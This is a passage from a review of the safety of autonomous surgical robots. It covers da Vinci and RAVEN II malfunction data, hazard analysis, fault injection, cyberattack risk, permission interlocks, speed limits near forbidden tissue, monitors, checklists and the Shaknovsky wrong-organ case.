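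Some instruments moved without a command. The 2015 version of the study describes a heart operation in which an arm moved for no known reason and the device on it damaged the muscle of the left ventricle. In a 2010 case, forceps felt stuck when the surgeon moved the hand control, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In a 2012 case, an arm jumped and its forceps tore an artery in the patient's chest. These are the closest documented events to an autonomous robot cutting without permission, although a surgeon was at the controls each time. Intuitive warns in its *Safety Information* that the da Vinci could malfunction and cause serious injury.

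Few of the deaths can be attributed to the machine. The researchers read 86 death reports from before 2013. Half gave the ordinary risks of the operation as the cause, and 27 gave no usable cause. But the FDA database probably misses most faults. Hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in about 3% of operations on average, roughly six times the rate Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated from the FDA reports.

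For newer machines, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) counts 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when an estimated 15.9 million operations took place. There were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, from any cause. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combines 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. Malfunctions occurred in 1.0% of operations and injured a patient in about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The da Vinci therefore appears reliable when a surgeon is there to notice a fault and take over by hand. About 99 in 100 malfunctions did no harm, but the surgeon may have prevented harm in many of them, so this record can't show how often an autonomous robot on the same hardware would hurt someone.

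### Four unsafe ways to close the scissors

Traditional safety analysis examines what happens if a part breaks, so it can miss accidents in which every part works. For example, a late message between two working computers could cause the mismatch between RAVEN II's software and its brakes.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system's commands could lead to accidents. Engineers first decide which accidents to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, each with a controller, the thing it controls and the feedback it receives. Finally, they identify when each command would be dangerous and what could cause that to happen. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the method to a robot that assists with breast X-rays.

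*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook's list of four ways a command can be unsafe. For a robot removing a gallbladder, the command "close scissors" could be unsafe in all four ways.

| The command is | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | An error in the arm's position has put the blades around the common bile duct | The robot cuts the wrong duct |
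| Not given when needed | The command to cut the cystic duct gets lost, and the robot lifts the gallbladder as if the duct were already cut | The pull tears the duct, perhaps where it joins the common bile duct |
| Given too early or too late | The command arrives before the last clip is on, or after a breath has moved the tissue | Bile leaks from the open duct, or the blades close on something else |
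| Held too long or stopped too soon | Current stays on in electric scissors after the duct has parted, or the blades stop halfway | Heat reaches the common bile duct, or the half-cut duct leaks |

A lost command is the easiest fault to overlook, because a robot that fails to cut seems safe. The danger comes when the robot starts the next step as if it had made the cut. Engineers can therefore require camera confirmation that the duct has parted before the robot lifts the gallbladder.

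Alemzadeh and colleagues also considered commands that the robot receives but does not follow. For example, if a cable in the forceps snaps, the command to let go has no effect, and moving the arm away could tear the tissue.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate whether an accident will happen once in a hundred operations or once in a million. Its results also depend on what the engineers think of. A team that had never heard of the illusion that makes surgeons cut the common bile duct might list "blades around the wrong duct" without finding its most likely cause. But the method covers combinations of events that a list of breakable parts would leave out.

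### Putting faults in on purpose

In fault injection, engineers insert errors into a system to test its safeguards. Alemzadeh and colleagues used STPA to choose the errors for RAVEN II. They simulated 45 scenarios in 2,146 experiments while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement, with no patient or tissue involved. Most errors had no visible effect, or crashed the system before the software had recorded the effect properly.

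When the researchers replaced the motor commands with a constant wrong value, both arms jumped so abruptly that their cables broke. In another experiment, the software wrongly estimated a motor's speed as zero while the robot was starting up, and the instruments overshot their starting position and hit the floor of the operating area. Briefly pausing the control software to insert an error could itself disturb the robot. The software missed its one-millisecond deadline, and the instruments vibrated and moved unintentionally.

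Of 23 scenarios with faulty console messages or calculations, six led to unintended movement, a collision or cable damage. In nine, a software check detected excessive motor current and triggered an emergency stop. The brakes also engaged whenever the safety controller stopped receiving a regular signal from the software. In 17 scenarios, most involving communication between the software and the hardware, no safeguard prevented the robot from freezing or becoming unavailable. Freezing is safer than sudden movement unless the robot's forceps are holding an artery.

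The experiments also showed that the software check on motor current could not detect errors that arose after it, on the way to the motors. There was no hardware check to catch them. The safety controller received no feedback from the motors or brakes either, although the robot's original specification had required it.

RAVEN II is a research machine that lacks safeguards a commercial robot may have, so these proportions do not carry over to the da Vinci. The speed of a jump is a more general problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated that RAVEN II's joints complete 90% of a sudden commanded movement in 9 to 26 milliseconds, about a hundredth of the time a person needs to correct it. A surgeon with a foot on the stop pedal could prevent a second jump, but automatic limits are needed to prevent the first.

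### Interference over networks

An attacker can also cause these faults deliberately. Bonaci and colleagues gave the first experimental evidence of this in surgical robots in 2015, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey that also covers attacks on other robots. Using a RAVEN II, they showed that an attacker could change or block the surgeon's intended movements, or take control of the robot. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022), in *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, call this a security failure, as distinct from a safety failure, which arises within the machine. The effect on the patient can be the same, since either failure can make an instrument move unexpectedly or stop.

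No documented case exists of an attacker moving a surgical robot's instrument inside a patient. But in March 2026, a cyberattack on Stryker, the maker of Mako, delayed some patients' operations because the company could not deliver products made for those patients. CNA's *Stryker cyberattack delays surgeries for some patients, Bloomberg News reports* quotes Stryker as saying that the attack did not affect any connected medical products. UNN's *Cyberattack on Stryker causes hospital operation delays* says that hospitals had difficulty using the company's robots, but it relays another outlet's report and gives no details. Neither account mentions a robot making a wrong movement. Intuitive reported a smaller breach that month, in which attackers obtained business data. Fierce Biotech quotes the company as saying that its robots are separate from its internal business network.

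Besides that separation, engineers can encrypt the messages between console and robot and verify who sent them, so that the robot rejects commands from unauthorised senders. Neither defence helps if an attacker has already reached the control software, so researchers have also developed monitors that check for suspicious movements. One from Alemzadeh's group distinguished malicious commands from genuine ones with 90% accuracy, according to the survey.

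That level of accuracy may be too low for an operating theatre. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even one false alarm in 1,000 decisions would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. It could detect a sudden error well below 1 mm but could miss the same error if it built up gradually. They needed a second check for slow drift, which compared the robot's readings with those of an external sensor over several hours. They tested only simulated interference, added to recordings of normal use.

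A slow attack would be particularly hard to recognise because it could look like ordinary cable stretch. A sudden one could resemble the jumps in the FDA reports. An investigator might be unable to tell an attack from a worn part unless the robot had recorded both the commands it received and the movements it made.

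## Engineering limits on where and when a robot can cut

The easiest way to make a robot wait for permission is to train or instruct its planner, the software that chooses the next action, to request the surgeon's approval before every cut. SRT-H's high-level policy is one such planner. Engineers can also build a separate component between the planner and the instrument to withhold the instrument's power until the surgeon approves.

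An instruction to ask works only while the planner is right about the situation. Suppose the planner misreads the surgical phase and treats the anatomy as already confirmed. It then cuts without asking, because the step at which it should have asked appears to be over. A separate component would still block this cut. Let $c$ be 1 when the planner requests a cut and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be 1 only while the surgeon's permission is in force. The instrument receives power only when $u$ is 1, where

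$u = c \times q$

When $q$ is 0, $u$ is 0 whatever the planner requests. An unauthorised cut can therefore happen only if the component also fails or somebody gave permission by mistake.

The component has to be separate in practice too. If the planner runs on the computer that stores $q$ and can overwrite it, a software error could give the robot permission. A broken wire or a late message should leave $q$ at 0, so that a fault blocks the cut. The component should also act as close to the instrument as possible, since RAVEN II's software check could not detect errors that arose after it. For electrosurgery, the component could be a switch on the current supply. For ordinary scissors, it would have to lock the motor that closes the blades. Forceps can tear a duct without current or blades, so the robot also needs limits on force and movement.

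Permission must also be specific. If $q = 1$ means only "the surgeon has approved a cut", approval to cut the cystic duct would also let the robot cut the common bile duct. The component should therefore check that the tool, place and time are within the authorised scope. The place is the hardest to check because tissue moves and the software can only estimate its position.

### A speed limit near forbidden tissue

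The simplest forbidden region lets the instrument move freely up to a boundary and blocks it there. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, object that such limits usually take effect abruptly, which can cause unintended movements that damage tissue. An arm moving at full speed also needs some distance to stop. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018) proposes a gentler method that limits only the instrument's speed towards the region. The instrument can still move freely along the boundary, for example to work beside a vessel, but the speed limit prevents it from running into the vessel.

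The usual mathematical form is the control barrier condition. Let $h$ be the distance from the instrument to the forbidden region and $v$ the speed at which the instrument approaches it. The condition is

$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \text{or, if the region is still,} \qquad v \le \alpha h$

Engineers choose $\alpha$, and a higher value allows faster movement near the region. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) describes this simple proportional form as standard for velocity-controlled robot arms. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the instrument is 5 mm away, it may approach at up to 10 mm per second. At 1 mm, the limit is 2 mm per second. An instrument that always moved at the limit would halve its distance about every 0.35 seconds and, in theory, never reach the region.

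A program called a safety filter applies this condition to every command. It passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. The filter works regardless of the planner's design, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, so the same filter could check commands from a fixed plan or a learned policy. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the filter acts after the software has combined the person's command with the robot's. A surgical robot that did the same could also limit the effect of a slip of the surgeon's hand.

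The limit of 10 mm per second assumes perfect information. Suppose the software's estimate of the duct's position may be wrong by $e = 1.5$ mm and is $\tau = 0.2$ seconds old. During the delay, the instrument can move closer by $v\tau$, so engineers can rely on a distance of only $h - e - v\tau$. The condition becomes

$v \le \alpha(h - e - v\tau), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le \frac{\alpha(h-e)}{1+\alpha\tau} = \frac{2 \times 3.5}{1.4} = 5 \text{ mm per second}$

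The two imperfections together halve the speed limit at 5 mm from the common bile duct. At 2 mm they reduce it from 4 to about 0.7 mm per second, and at 1.5 mm the instrument is not allowed to move any closer. If the cystic duct has to be cut that close, the robot must leave the cut to the surgeon unless it can locate the ducts more precisely.

Tissue movement also lowers the speed at which the instrument may approach. Leaving aside error and delay, if breathing pushes the duct towards the instrument at 4 mm per second, an instrument 5 mm away may approach at no more than 6 mm per second. If it is closer than 2 mm, it must back away. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018) extends the method to moving objects and reports that it prevented collisions on a real robotic system. That system located objects with markers and a tracking camera. A bile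 duct has no markers, so the robot would have to find it in the image.

Even with a perfect image, the guarantee depends on how well the arm follows its commands. The theorem that Kim, Iturrate and colleagues use requires the arm to correct errors in its speed faster than the limit tightens. If something disturbs the arm, the theorem covers only a smaller forbidden region, so the tip may cross the original edge by an amount that depends on the disturbance. Engineers can allow for this by enlarging the region. In electrosurgery, they also have to add the distance that heat spreads from the tip.

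### A region around the wrong duct

Kim, Iturrate and colleagues tested their controller in a simulation of an endoscopic robot that cuts around early tumours in the lining of the gut. Each tumour had a forbidden region around it, because cutting into one spoils it for examination under the microscope. The condition for tumour $n$ was

$\lVert x - P_n \rVert \ge r_n$

where $x$ is the position of the robot's tip, $P_n$ the centre of the tumour and $r_n$ the radius of the region. The robot cut out one tumour whole without damaging it or cutting into its neighbour. But the researchers assumed that the software had already found the tumours, so $P_n$ was correct from the start. Their result is good evidence that the filter can protect a given region, but it does not bear on whether the region is around the right tissue.

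In a gallbladder operation, the software might label the common bile duct as the cystic duct and put the forbidden region around some other tube. The filter would measure $h$ from that tube. It would slow the blades near tissue that needs no protection and let them close on the common bile duct, while every command satisfied the condition. A lower $\alpha$ or a wider margin would not help, because it would only protect the wrong tube more strictly.

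Engineers can reduce this problem by instead defining a region that the robot may not leave. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) keeps a stitching robot inside an ellipsoid that the user defines, so that it cannot pull the needle hard enough to tear the tissue. Engineers could confine a cutting robot to a similar region, a few millimetres wide, around a point the surgeon marks on the duct. This would protect every structure outside the region, including those no program has labelled. The surgeon could still mark the wrong duct, and the region would have to follow the marked point as the tissue moved.

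### Five conditions for electric current

The rabbit study, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, used a stricter safeguard than an instruction to ask. The policy could request electric current, but the current flowed only if five conditions were met at the same time.

| Condition | What it tests | Could it block a cut that nobody has approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Whether the policy's signal for current is strong enough | Only if the signal is weak |
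| Two consecutive requests | Whether the signal persists | Only if the error is brief |
| Closed jaw | The mechanical state of the cutting instrument | Only if the jaw is open |
| Armed state | Whether the electrosurgery is ready for use | Only if nobody has armed it |
| Operator interlock | Whether a person has released the current | Yes, if the person withholds the release |

The operator's release is the only condition that clearly tests permission. The paper names the armed state but doesn't describe it. A person probably decides when to arm the equipment, but that doesn't mean they have approved a particular cut. The closed-jaw condition is purely mechanical and is met whether the jaw has closed on the right tissue or the wrong tissue.

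The threshold and the repeated request both depend on the policy's own output, so neither tests permission or mechanics. If the policy wrongly requested current 1.9% of the time, as it did on recordings, and its errors were independent, two wrong requests in a row would occur about once in 2,800 pairs. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so an error in one will often recur in the next. Requiring a second request therefore helps much more against a momentary flicker in the signal than against a misread scene.

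The operator's release gives more or less protection depending on its timing. If the operator held the release throughout the run, the policy could control when and where the robot cut. If the operator waited until the jaws had closed on the right tissue, they were approving that particular cut. The paper does not report which happened, or how often each condition blocked a request, so the three successful operations can't show how much the interlock contributed.

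### Monitors that watch the movement

A runtime monitor checks the robot continuously, unlike an interlock, which acts at one moment. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, built such a monitor for the RAVEN II robot. Five people new to the console used the robot to move blocks, as a substitute for removing dead tissue. The researchers used clean runs to learn the normal range of positions and jaw angles at each stage of the task, and the monitor gave a warning when the instrument left that range. The researchers then altered the recorded commands to make the instrument jump or drop its block, and used video that the monitor did not receive to check whether a failure had occurred.

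| Fault | Limits | Failures predicted | False alarms in runs without a failure | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Strict | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.7 s |
| Sudden jump | Looser | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Dropped block | Strict | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 14.4 s |
| Dropped block | Looser | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 11.4 s |

The monitor predicted dropped blocks well because the jaws had usually been too wide for some time before the block fell. Jumps were much harder to predict. The looser limits caught none of them. The strict limits caught all of them but gave a false alarm in most of the harmless runs, so a surgeon would soon distrust the monitor at that setting.

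*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) replaced the fixed ranges with trained models. One model recognised the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and a second checked that gesture for errors. The researchers used 39 recordings of stitching on a research da Vinci, in which they had labelled 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous. They also used 115 runs of the block task on a simulated RAVEN II, most with deliberate faults.

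The monitor's reported F1 score was 0.76 for stitching and 0.88 for the blocks. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught, and its maximum is 1. In a separate test, the second model was given the correct gestures. It caught 76% of the erroneous moments in stitching and wrongly flagged 27% of the normal ones. For the blocks, it caught 62% and wrongly flagged 13%.

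According to the paper's detailed results, the alarm came on average 57 milliseconds after a stitching error began and 1,693 milliseconds after a block error began. The abstract calls these delays "reaction time" windows, which makes them sound like warning times. The monitor detected only 44% of the stitching errors and 28% of the block errors beforehand. With such delays, an alarm would usually come too late for a sudden jump like those of RAVEN II.

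Neither monitor would prevent misidentification. Both receive only the robot's movements, and the errors in the experiments were clumsy movements, such as dropping the needle or taking several attempts to position it. A robot that smoothly clips and cuts the common bile duct moves almost exactly as it would if it were cutting the cystic duct.

### Stopping when the models disagree

A robot could also stop when its policy is uncertain. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, using a research da Vinci that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a required shape but did not cut them. Five models, trained on the same simulated examples from different random starting points, each proposed a movement, and the robot carried out the average. If the proposals differ widely, the scene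 may be unlike anything in the training data.

On familiar tasks, the models succeeded in all 20 attempts. When the grip was poor, the shape was unusual or the task needed several steps, they failed in 14 of 15 attempts. The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly. The change in disagreement after the first movement predicted it much better, because disagreement tended to fall more sharply in attempts that went on to succeed. The researchers used 30 attempts to set thresholds for this change, one for the position of the proposed movement and one for its rotation, and then ran 40 more. When the change crossed a threshold, a person took over and finished the task.

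Without help, the models would have failed in 21 of the 40 attempts. With the position threshold, the system requested help in 19 of those 21 and in four of the 19 that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 21%. The failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%. When crossing either threshold stopped the robot, the system missed one failure but gave nine false alarms (47%).

Whether one fewer missed failure is worth five more false alarms is a matter of judgement. Thompson and colleagues count a false alarm as harmful only if the distraction causes a failure elsewhere. By that measure, using both thresholds is better if fewer than one in five false alarms causes such a failure. In an operating theatre, an unnecessary stop can also harm the patient directly, for example by prolonging the anaesthetic or interrupting a cut, so the acceptable number of false alarms would probably be lower.

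Failures would also be much rarer in practice than in an experiment where half the attempts fail. Suppose that 1 in 300 cuts went wrong and that a monitor had the same error rates as the position threshold. In 300 cuts, it would give about 63 false alarms and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the real failure. The thresholds may also need adjusting for each task. When Thompson and colleagues tried a two-armed version, the position threshold led to seven requests for help in ten attempts, only one of them necessary. The rotation threshold led only to the necessary request.

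Before it starts, the robot can also check whether the situation resembles the demonstrations it learned from. In the rabbit study, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' starting position with their range in the demonstrations. All six were within range for the first rabbit, but only four were for the second and third. The policy ran anyway and succeeded both times. An interlock requiring all six to be within range would have blocked both operations, but two successes are too few to justify ignoring the check.

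### Maps of where to cut

A check needs information about the anatomy to prevent misidentification. Several programs colour the surgeon's camera image to show where it is safe to cut. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes GoNoGoNet, which was trained on areas that experts had marked as safe or dangerous in gallbladder operations. According to *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, the "Go" zone lies near the lower edge of the gallbladder, where dissection is unlikely to cause a major bile duct injury. The "No-Go" zone lies deeper, towards the main bile duct and the liver's large vessels. Anything the program leaves unmarked is "in-between".

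A surgeon can look again at tissue between the Go and No-Go zones, but a robot's controller has to either allow a cut there or block it. If the controller blocks cuts only in the No-Go zone, the robot can cut dangerous tissue that was mistakenly left out of that zone. Allowing cuts only in the Go zone is clearly safer because the same mistake would stop the robot, although the robot will stop more often.

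The robot may stop very often. Cosma and colleagues report that when researchers tested maps of this kind on outside data, the F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for the safe zone and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the dangerous zone. The program found only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. For the dangerous zone, if missed areas and false marks were equally common, a score of 0.80 would mean that a fifth of it went unmarked. These averages do not show how often the program marks the common bile duct as safe, which matters most for a robot.

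*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that bases its marked areas on a published guideline. It highlights the surface of the gallbladder, where the surgeon should dissect, and an "alert zone" below a line between landmarks on the liver and the gallbladder's neck. The team trained it on videos of 73 operations. A line between landmarks is easier to verify than a general impression of danger, but inflammation can hide the landmarks too.

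A program could also check whether the anatomy is clear enough for any cut. Surgeons aim for the critical view of safety before they clip anything. They clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the main duct, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) cites video reviews showing that surgeons often had not reached this view when they believed they had. An independent program could therefore block the clip applier until it had also confirmed the view.

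Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge such a program. If the view is complete in 90 of 100 operations, a program that labels every view complete is right 90% of the time but allows all ten unsafe cuts. A hospital needs to know how many incomplete views the program accepts as complete. The hospital also needs a plan for patients whose inflammation makes the complete view impossible or unsafe to obtain, because a strict interlock would never release the clip applier for them.

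Most of these programs are far from controlling a robot. Of the 39 reports that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, eight had validated a program on later operations or on data from other hospitals, six had shown that a program could run during operations, and one had followed a program after its introduction.

### When two checks share a mistake

Adding a second check seems to make a robot much safer. If each of two checks misses one dangerous case in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same case only once in 10,000. But if both rely on the same misleading image, they miss the same cases, and the second check adds nothing. Most pairs of checks fall in between. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of each check's misses has a cause that also defeats the other, and the rest are independent. With a miss rate of $p = 0.01$, the chance that both miss is

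$P = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both checks miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, both checks will miss together about ten times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Finding out what the checks have in common helps more than making each one more accurate.

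In a gallbladder operation, a policy and a program that draws the forbidden region may use the same camera, so tissue that hides the cystic duct hides it from both. They may also be trained on data from the same hospitals, labelled by the same experts. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes how a model can rely on equipment visible in the picture. If both models had learned that the cystic duct is usually the tube next to the clip applier, both would mistake another duct for the cystic duct as soon as the clip applier approached it.

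Agreement among Thompson and colleagues' five models has the same weakness. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points. Their outputs could differ for an unfamiliar piece of meat, but if the training data contained a consistent mistake, all five would probably learn it. The robot would then detect no disagreement and carry on.

A surgeon looking at the same screen is not fully independent either, because the illusion that leads surgeons to cut the common bile duct arises from what the camera shows. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts or an injected dye that makes them glow under near-infrared light. These methods may reveal a duct that looks ordinary in the camera image. Someone still has to read the result correctly, and in the injuries Way and colleagues studied, surgeons misread most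 of the X-rays that showed the damage. The team should therefore interpret the dye image or X-ray before seeing the robot's label, so that the label does not influence the reading.

Engineers can also measure the overlap directly by running both checks on the same set of difficult recordings and counting the cases that both get wrong. The set would have to be large, because a check that misses one dangerous case in 100 would produce only about ten misses in 1,000.

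### Stopping safely when the patient is bleeding

Every limit described so far ends with the robot stopping, so the stop itself has to be safe. Before the first clip is placed, the robot can simply switch off the current, open any empty instrument and back away slowly. Halfway through an operation, the same response could be dangerous. If the forceps are squeezing a torn artery, opening them restarts the bleeding. If the arm locks rigidly while the patient keeps breathing, the forceps can pull on the artery and enlarge the tear. The robot should instead keep its grip and let the arm give way slightly as the tissue moves.

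A stop should therefore end the planner's control without switching everything off. The camera, light and suction need to stay on so that the surgeon can see, and the surgeon may need electric current to seal the vessel. Setting $q$ to 0 should therefore block the planner's requests but leave the surgeon's pedal working. An emergency button that cuts all power is still necessary if an arm is out of control, but it is the wrong response to most alarms.

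Blood also enlarges the forbidden region, because the software locates the ducts less precisely as blood covers them. If the possible error grows from 1.5 mm to 5 mm, an instrument 5 mm from the common bile duct is no longer allowed to move closer. This is right for cutting, but the bleeding vessel may lie within those 5 mm. Relaxing the limit would let the robot place clips where it cannot see, and one of them could close the common bile duct. Pressing on the area with a swab needs much less precision than clipping, so it is a better automatic response, provided the authorised scope includes it.

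There is little evidence on how well robots can do this. The monitoring experiments used blocks, practice stitches and dead tissue, none of which bleeds like a living patient. In the rabbit study, neither of two limits interrupted the policy in the middle of a cut. One led the controller to stop the fourth run before the policy had acted. The other would have stopped a run if an instrument strained more than 5 mm against its entry point, but this happened only while a person was operating the robot.

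Researchers could test such interruptions in anaesthetised animals by stopping the robot at random moments, including while it holds a bleeding vessel. They would need to measure how much blood the animal loses before a surgeon takes over, and how long the robot can keep the vessel closed. If the robot can hold an artery safely for 20 seconds, the surgeon must always be able to take over in less time.

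## Human approval, supervision and takeover

A surgeon can take over from the robot in time only if she is watching, understands what has gone wrong and can still do the operation by hand. Human surgeons sometimes remove the wrong tissue even though they usually work alongside an anaesthetist, nurses and often a second surgeon. Those cases are the best evidence of which mistakes a person in the room is likely to stop.

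### Wrong-site surgery by people

Wrong-site surgery means operating on the wrong patient, side or part of the body. *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery* (Kwaan, Studdert and colleagues, 2006) reports 25 cases outside the spine in the files of an insurer whose hospitals had performed 2.8 million operations, or about one in 113,000. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) shows that in US veterans' hospitals, reported operating-room cases that harmed the patient fell from 1.74 per 100,000 procedures in 2000 to 0.47 in 2017. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, received a little over 100 reports of wrong surgery in each of 2023 and 2024. Most of that reporting is voluntary, so the true number is higher.

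Hospitals do not normally count a cut common bile duct as wrong-site surgery. The lowest published rate for this injury is 0.15% of keyhole gallbladder removals, which is still more than 150 times the rate Kwaan and colleagues reported for wrong-site surgery in general. The usual precautions against wrong-site surgery are therefore aimed at the rarer mistake.

On 21 August 2024, William Bryan, aged 70, was due to have his spleen removed by keyhole surgery in Florida. According to the Walton County Sheriff’s Office's *Walton County Grand Jury Indicts Doctor in Operating‑Room Death of Alabama Man*, the surgeon, Thomas Shaknovsky, removed his liver instead, and Bryan bled to death on the operating table. The state suspended Shaknovsky's licence in an emergency order that September. The order, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Florida Suspends Doctor’s License After Fatal Surgery That Removed Wrong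 Organ* (2024), records his claim that he fired a stapler "blindly" into the abdomen and took out what he believed was the spleen. Mahoning Matters reports that the order calls the organ a "readily-identifiable liver" and describes the staff's shock when he named it as the spleen. Bryan's widow says the surgeon told her that a ruptured spleen had killed her husband, and she learned the real cause from the autopsy (WUSF (2026)).

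In April 2026 a grand jury indicted Shaknovsky for second-degree manslaughter, meaning it found probable cause to charge him, not that he is guilty. He could face up to 15 years in prison, according to Hindustan Times' *Surgeon faces manslaughter charge after allegedly removing wrong organ during surgery*. He denies intentional wrongdoing. He said under oath that he was so upset he "couldn't tell the difference" between the organs, according to Inquisitr's *Surgeon Removed Wrong Organ From Patient, Leading to His Death*, which relays NBC News. IBTimes UK's *Florida Doctor Thomas Chagnovsky Indicted for Manslaughter After Allegedly Removing Patient's Liver*, which misspells his name, reported that month that the widow's civil suit was continuing, with no trial date set. Alabama had also suspended his licence, in an order saying he "may constitute an immediate danger", according to the Alabama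 Board of Medical Examiners' *Alabama Suspends Medical License of Florida Doctor Accused of Fatal Surgical Error*.

On these accounts, Shaknovsky had the right patient and the right operation, so checking both before the first cut would have found nothing wrong. Several trained people were present, but according to Inquisitr, some were performing chest compressions when he removed the organ. Extra observers are least useful in an emergency, when they are all busy with other tasks. The order also accuses him of pressing staff to go along with his version of events, according to extracts published by the family's lawyers, Zarzaur Law. A robot would not pressure staff, but a nurse may still hesitate to stop an expensive machine that the surgeon trusts.

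### Checks before the first cut

Hospitals have two main defences against wrong-site surgery. The surgeon marks the site on the patient's skin, preferably while the patient is awake and can object. Just before the incision, the whole team stops for a "time-out" and confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the site. In 2004, the Joint Commission made both compulsory in the hospitals it accredits. The World Health Organization's 2008 surgical checklist, which includes the time-out, has 19 items that the team goes through in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room.

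A surgical site mark can also be wrong. The Hospitalist describes a Florida urologist who chose a patient's right testicle as the operating site, although the patient had consented to surgery on the left. He operated on the right testicle, realised his mistake and then operated on the left. A robot aligned with that mark would also have started on the wrong side. The team has to compare the mark with the consent form and, if possible, with what the patient says. Kwaan and colleagues judged that marking and the other required checks might have prevented eight of the 13 cases for which they had medical records.

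The best-known evidence for checklists is *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), a study of about 3,700 patients before the checklist was introduced and about 4,000 afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no separate control group, and staff who knew that researchers were observing them may have become more careful in other ways.

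In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist and found almost no effect. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes could be due to chance. Defenders of checklists replied that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist is meant to prompt. A later trial partly supports them. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, but ordering a hospital to adopt one does not ensure that its teams will use it properly.

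None of these studies could show whether checklists prevent wrong-site surgery. At a rate of one case in 113,000 operations, the roughly 216,000 operations in the Ontario study would include about two cases, too few to show an effect. The argument for checking the patient and the side rests mostly on common sense, and the check takes so little time that a trial is hardly necessary.

For a robot, the surgical time-out would have to include a check of the plan loaded in the machine. Even then, it would catch only some of the errors that lead to unauthorised removal.

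| Error | Would a check before the first cut catch it? |
|---|---|
| Plan for another patient | Yes, if someone compares the name on the plan with the wristband |
| Plan for the wrong side | Yes, if the consent form is right and someone compares it with the plan |
| Cut drawn 5 mm too deep | Only if the surgeon also rereads the measurements |
| Tracker knocked during the operation | No, it happens later |
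| Common bile duct taken for the cystic duct | No, tissue still covers both |
| Arm that jumps without a command | No |

### Three forms of supervision

The simplest form of supervision is for the surgeon to approve the whole plan once. She can take her time, ask a colleague and change her mind before the patient is at risk. This suits bone surgery but not gallbladder removal, where she cannot yet see the structures she would be approving.

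For *A surgical activity model of laparoscopic cholecystectomy for co-operation with collaborative robots*, Younis, Yamlahi and colleagues (2024) labelled every action in 20 videos of gallbladder removal, ten on patients and ten on pig organs. They allowed the labels "cystic duct" and "cystic artery" only at the moment of clipping or cutting, because fat covered the structures before then and naming them would have been guesswork. A surgeon cannot sensibly approve cutting a tube at the start of the operation if people replaying a video cannot reliably say which tube an instrument is working towards.

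A surgeon cannot approve every action a robot takes, because she would have no time for anything else. Younis and colleagues counted 22,351 actions by the surgeon and assistant in 11.7 hours of video, or about one every two seconds. But most of those actions are harmless. Grasping and holding made up 83.5% of the time the assistant spent handling tissue, and a grasp can usually be undone. The surgeon therefore need only approve the few irreversible steps.

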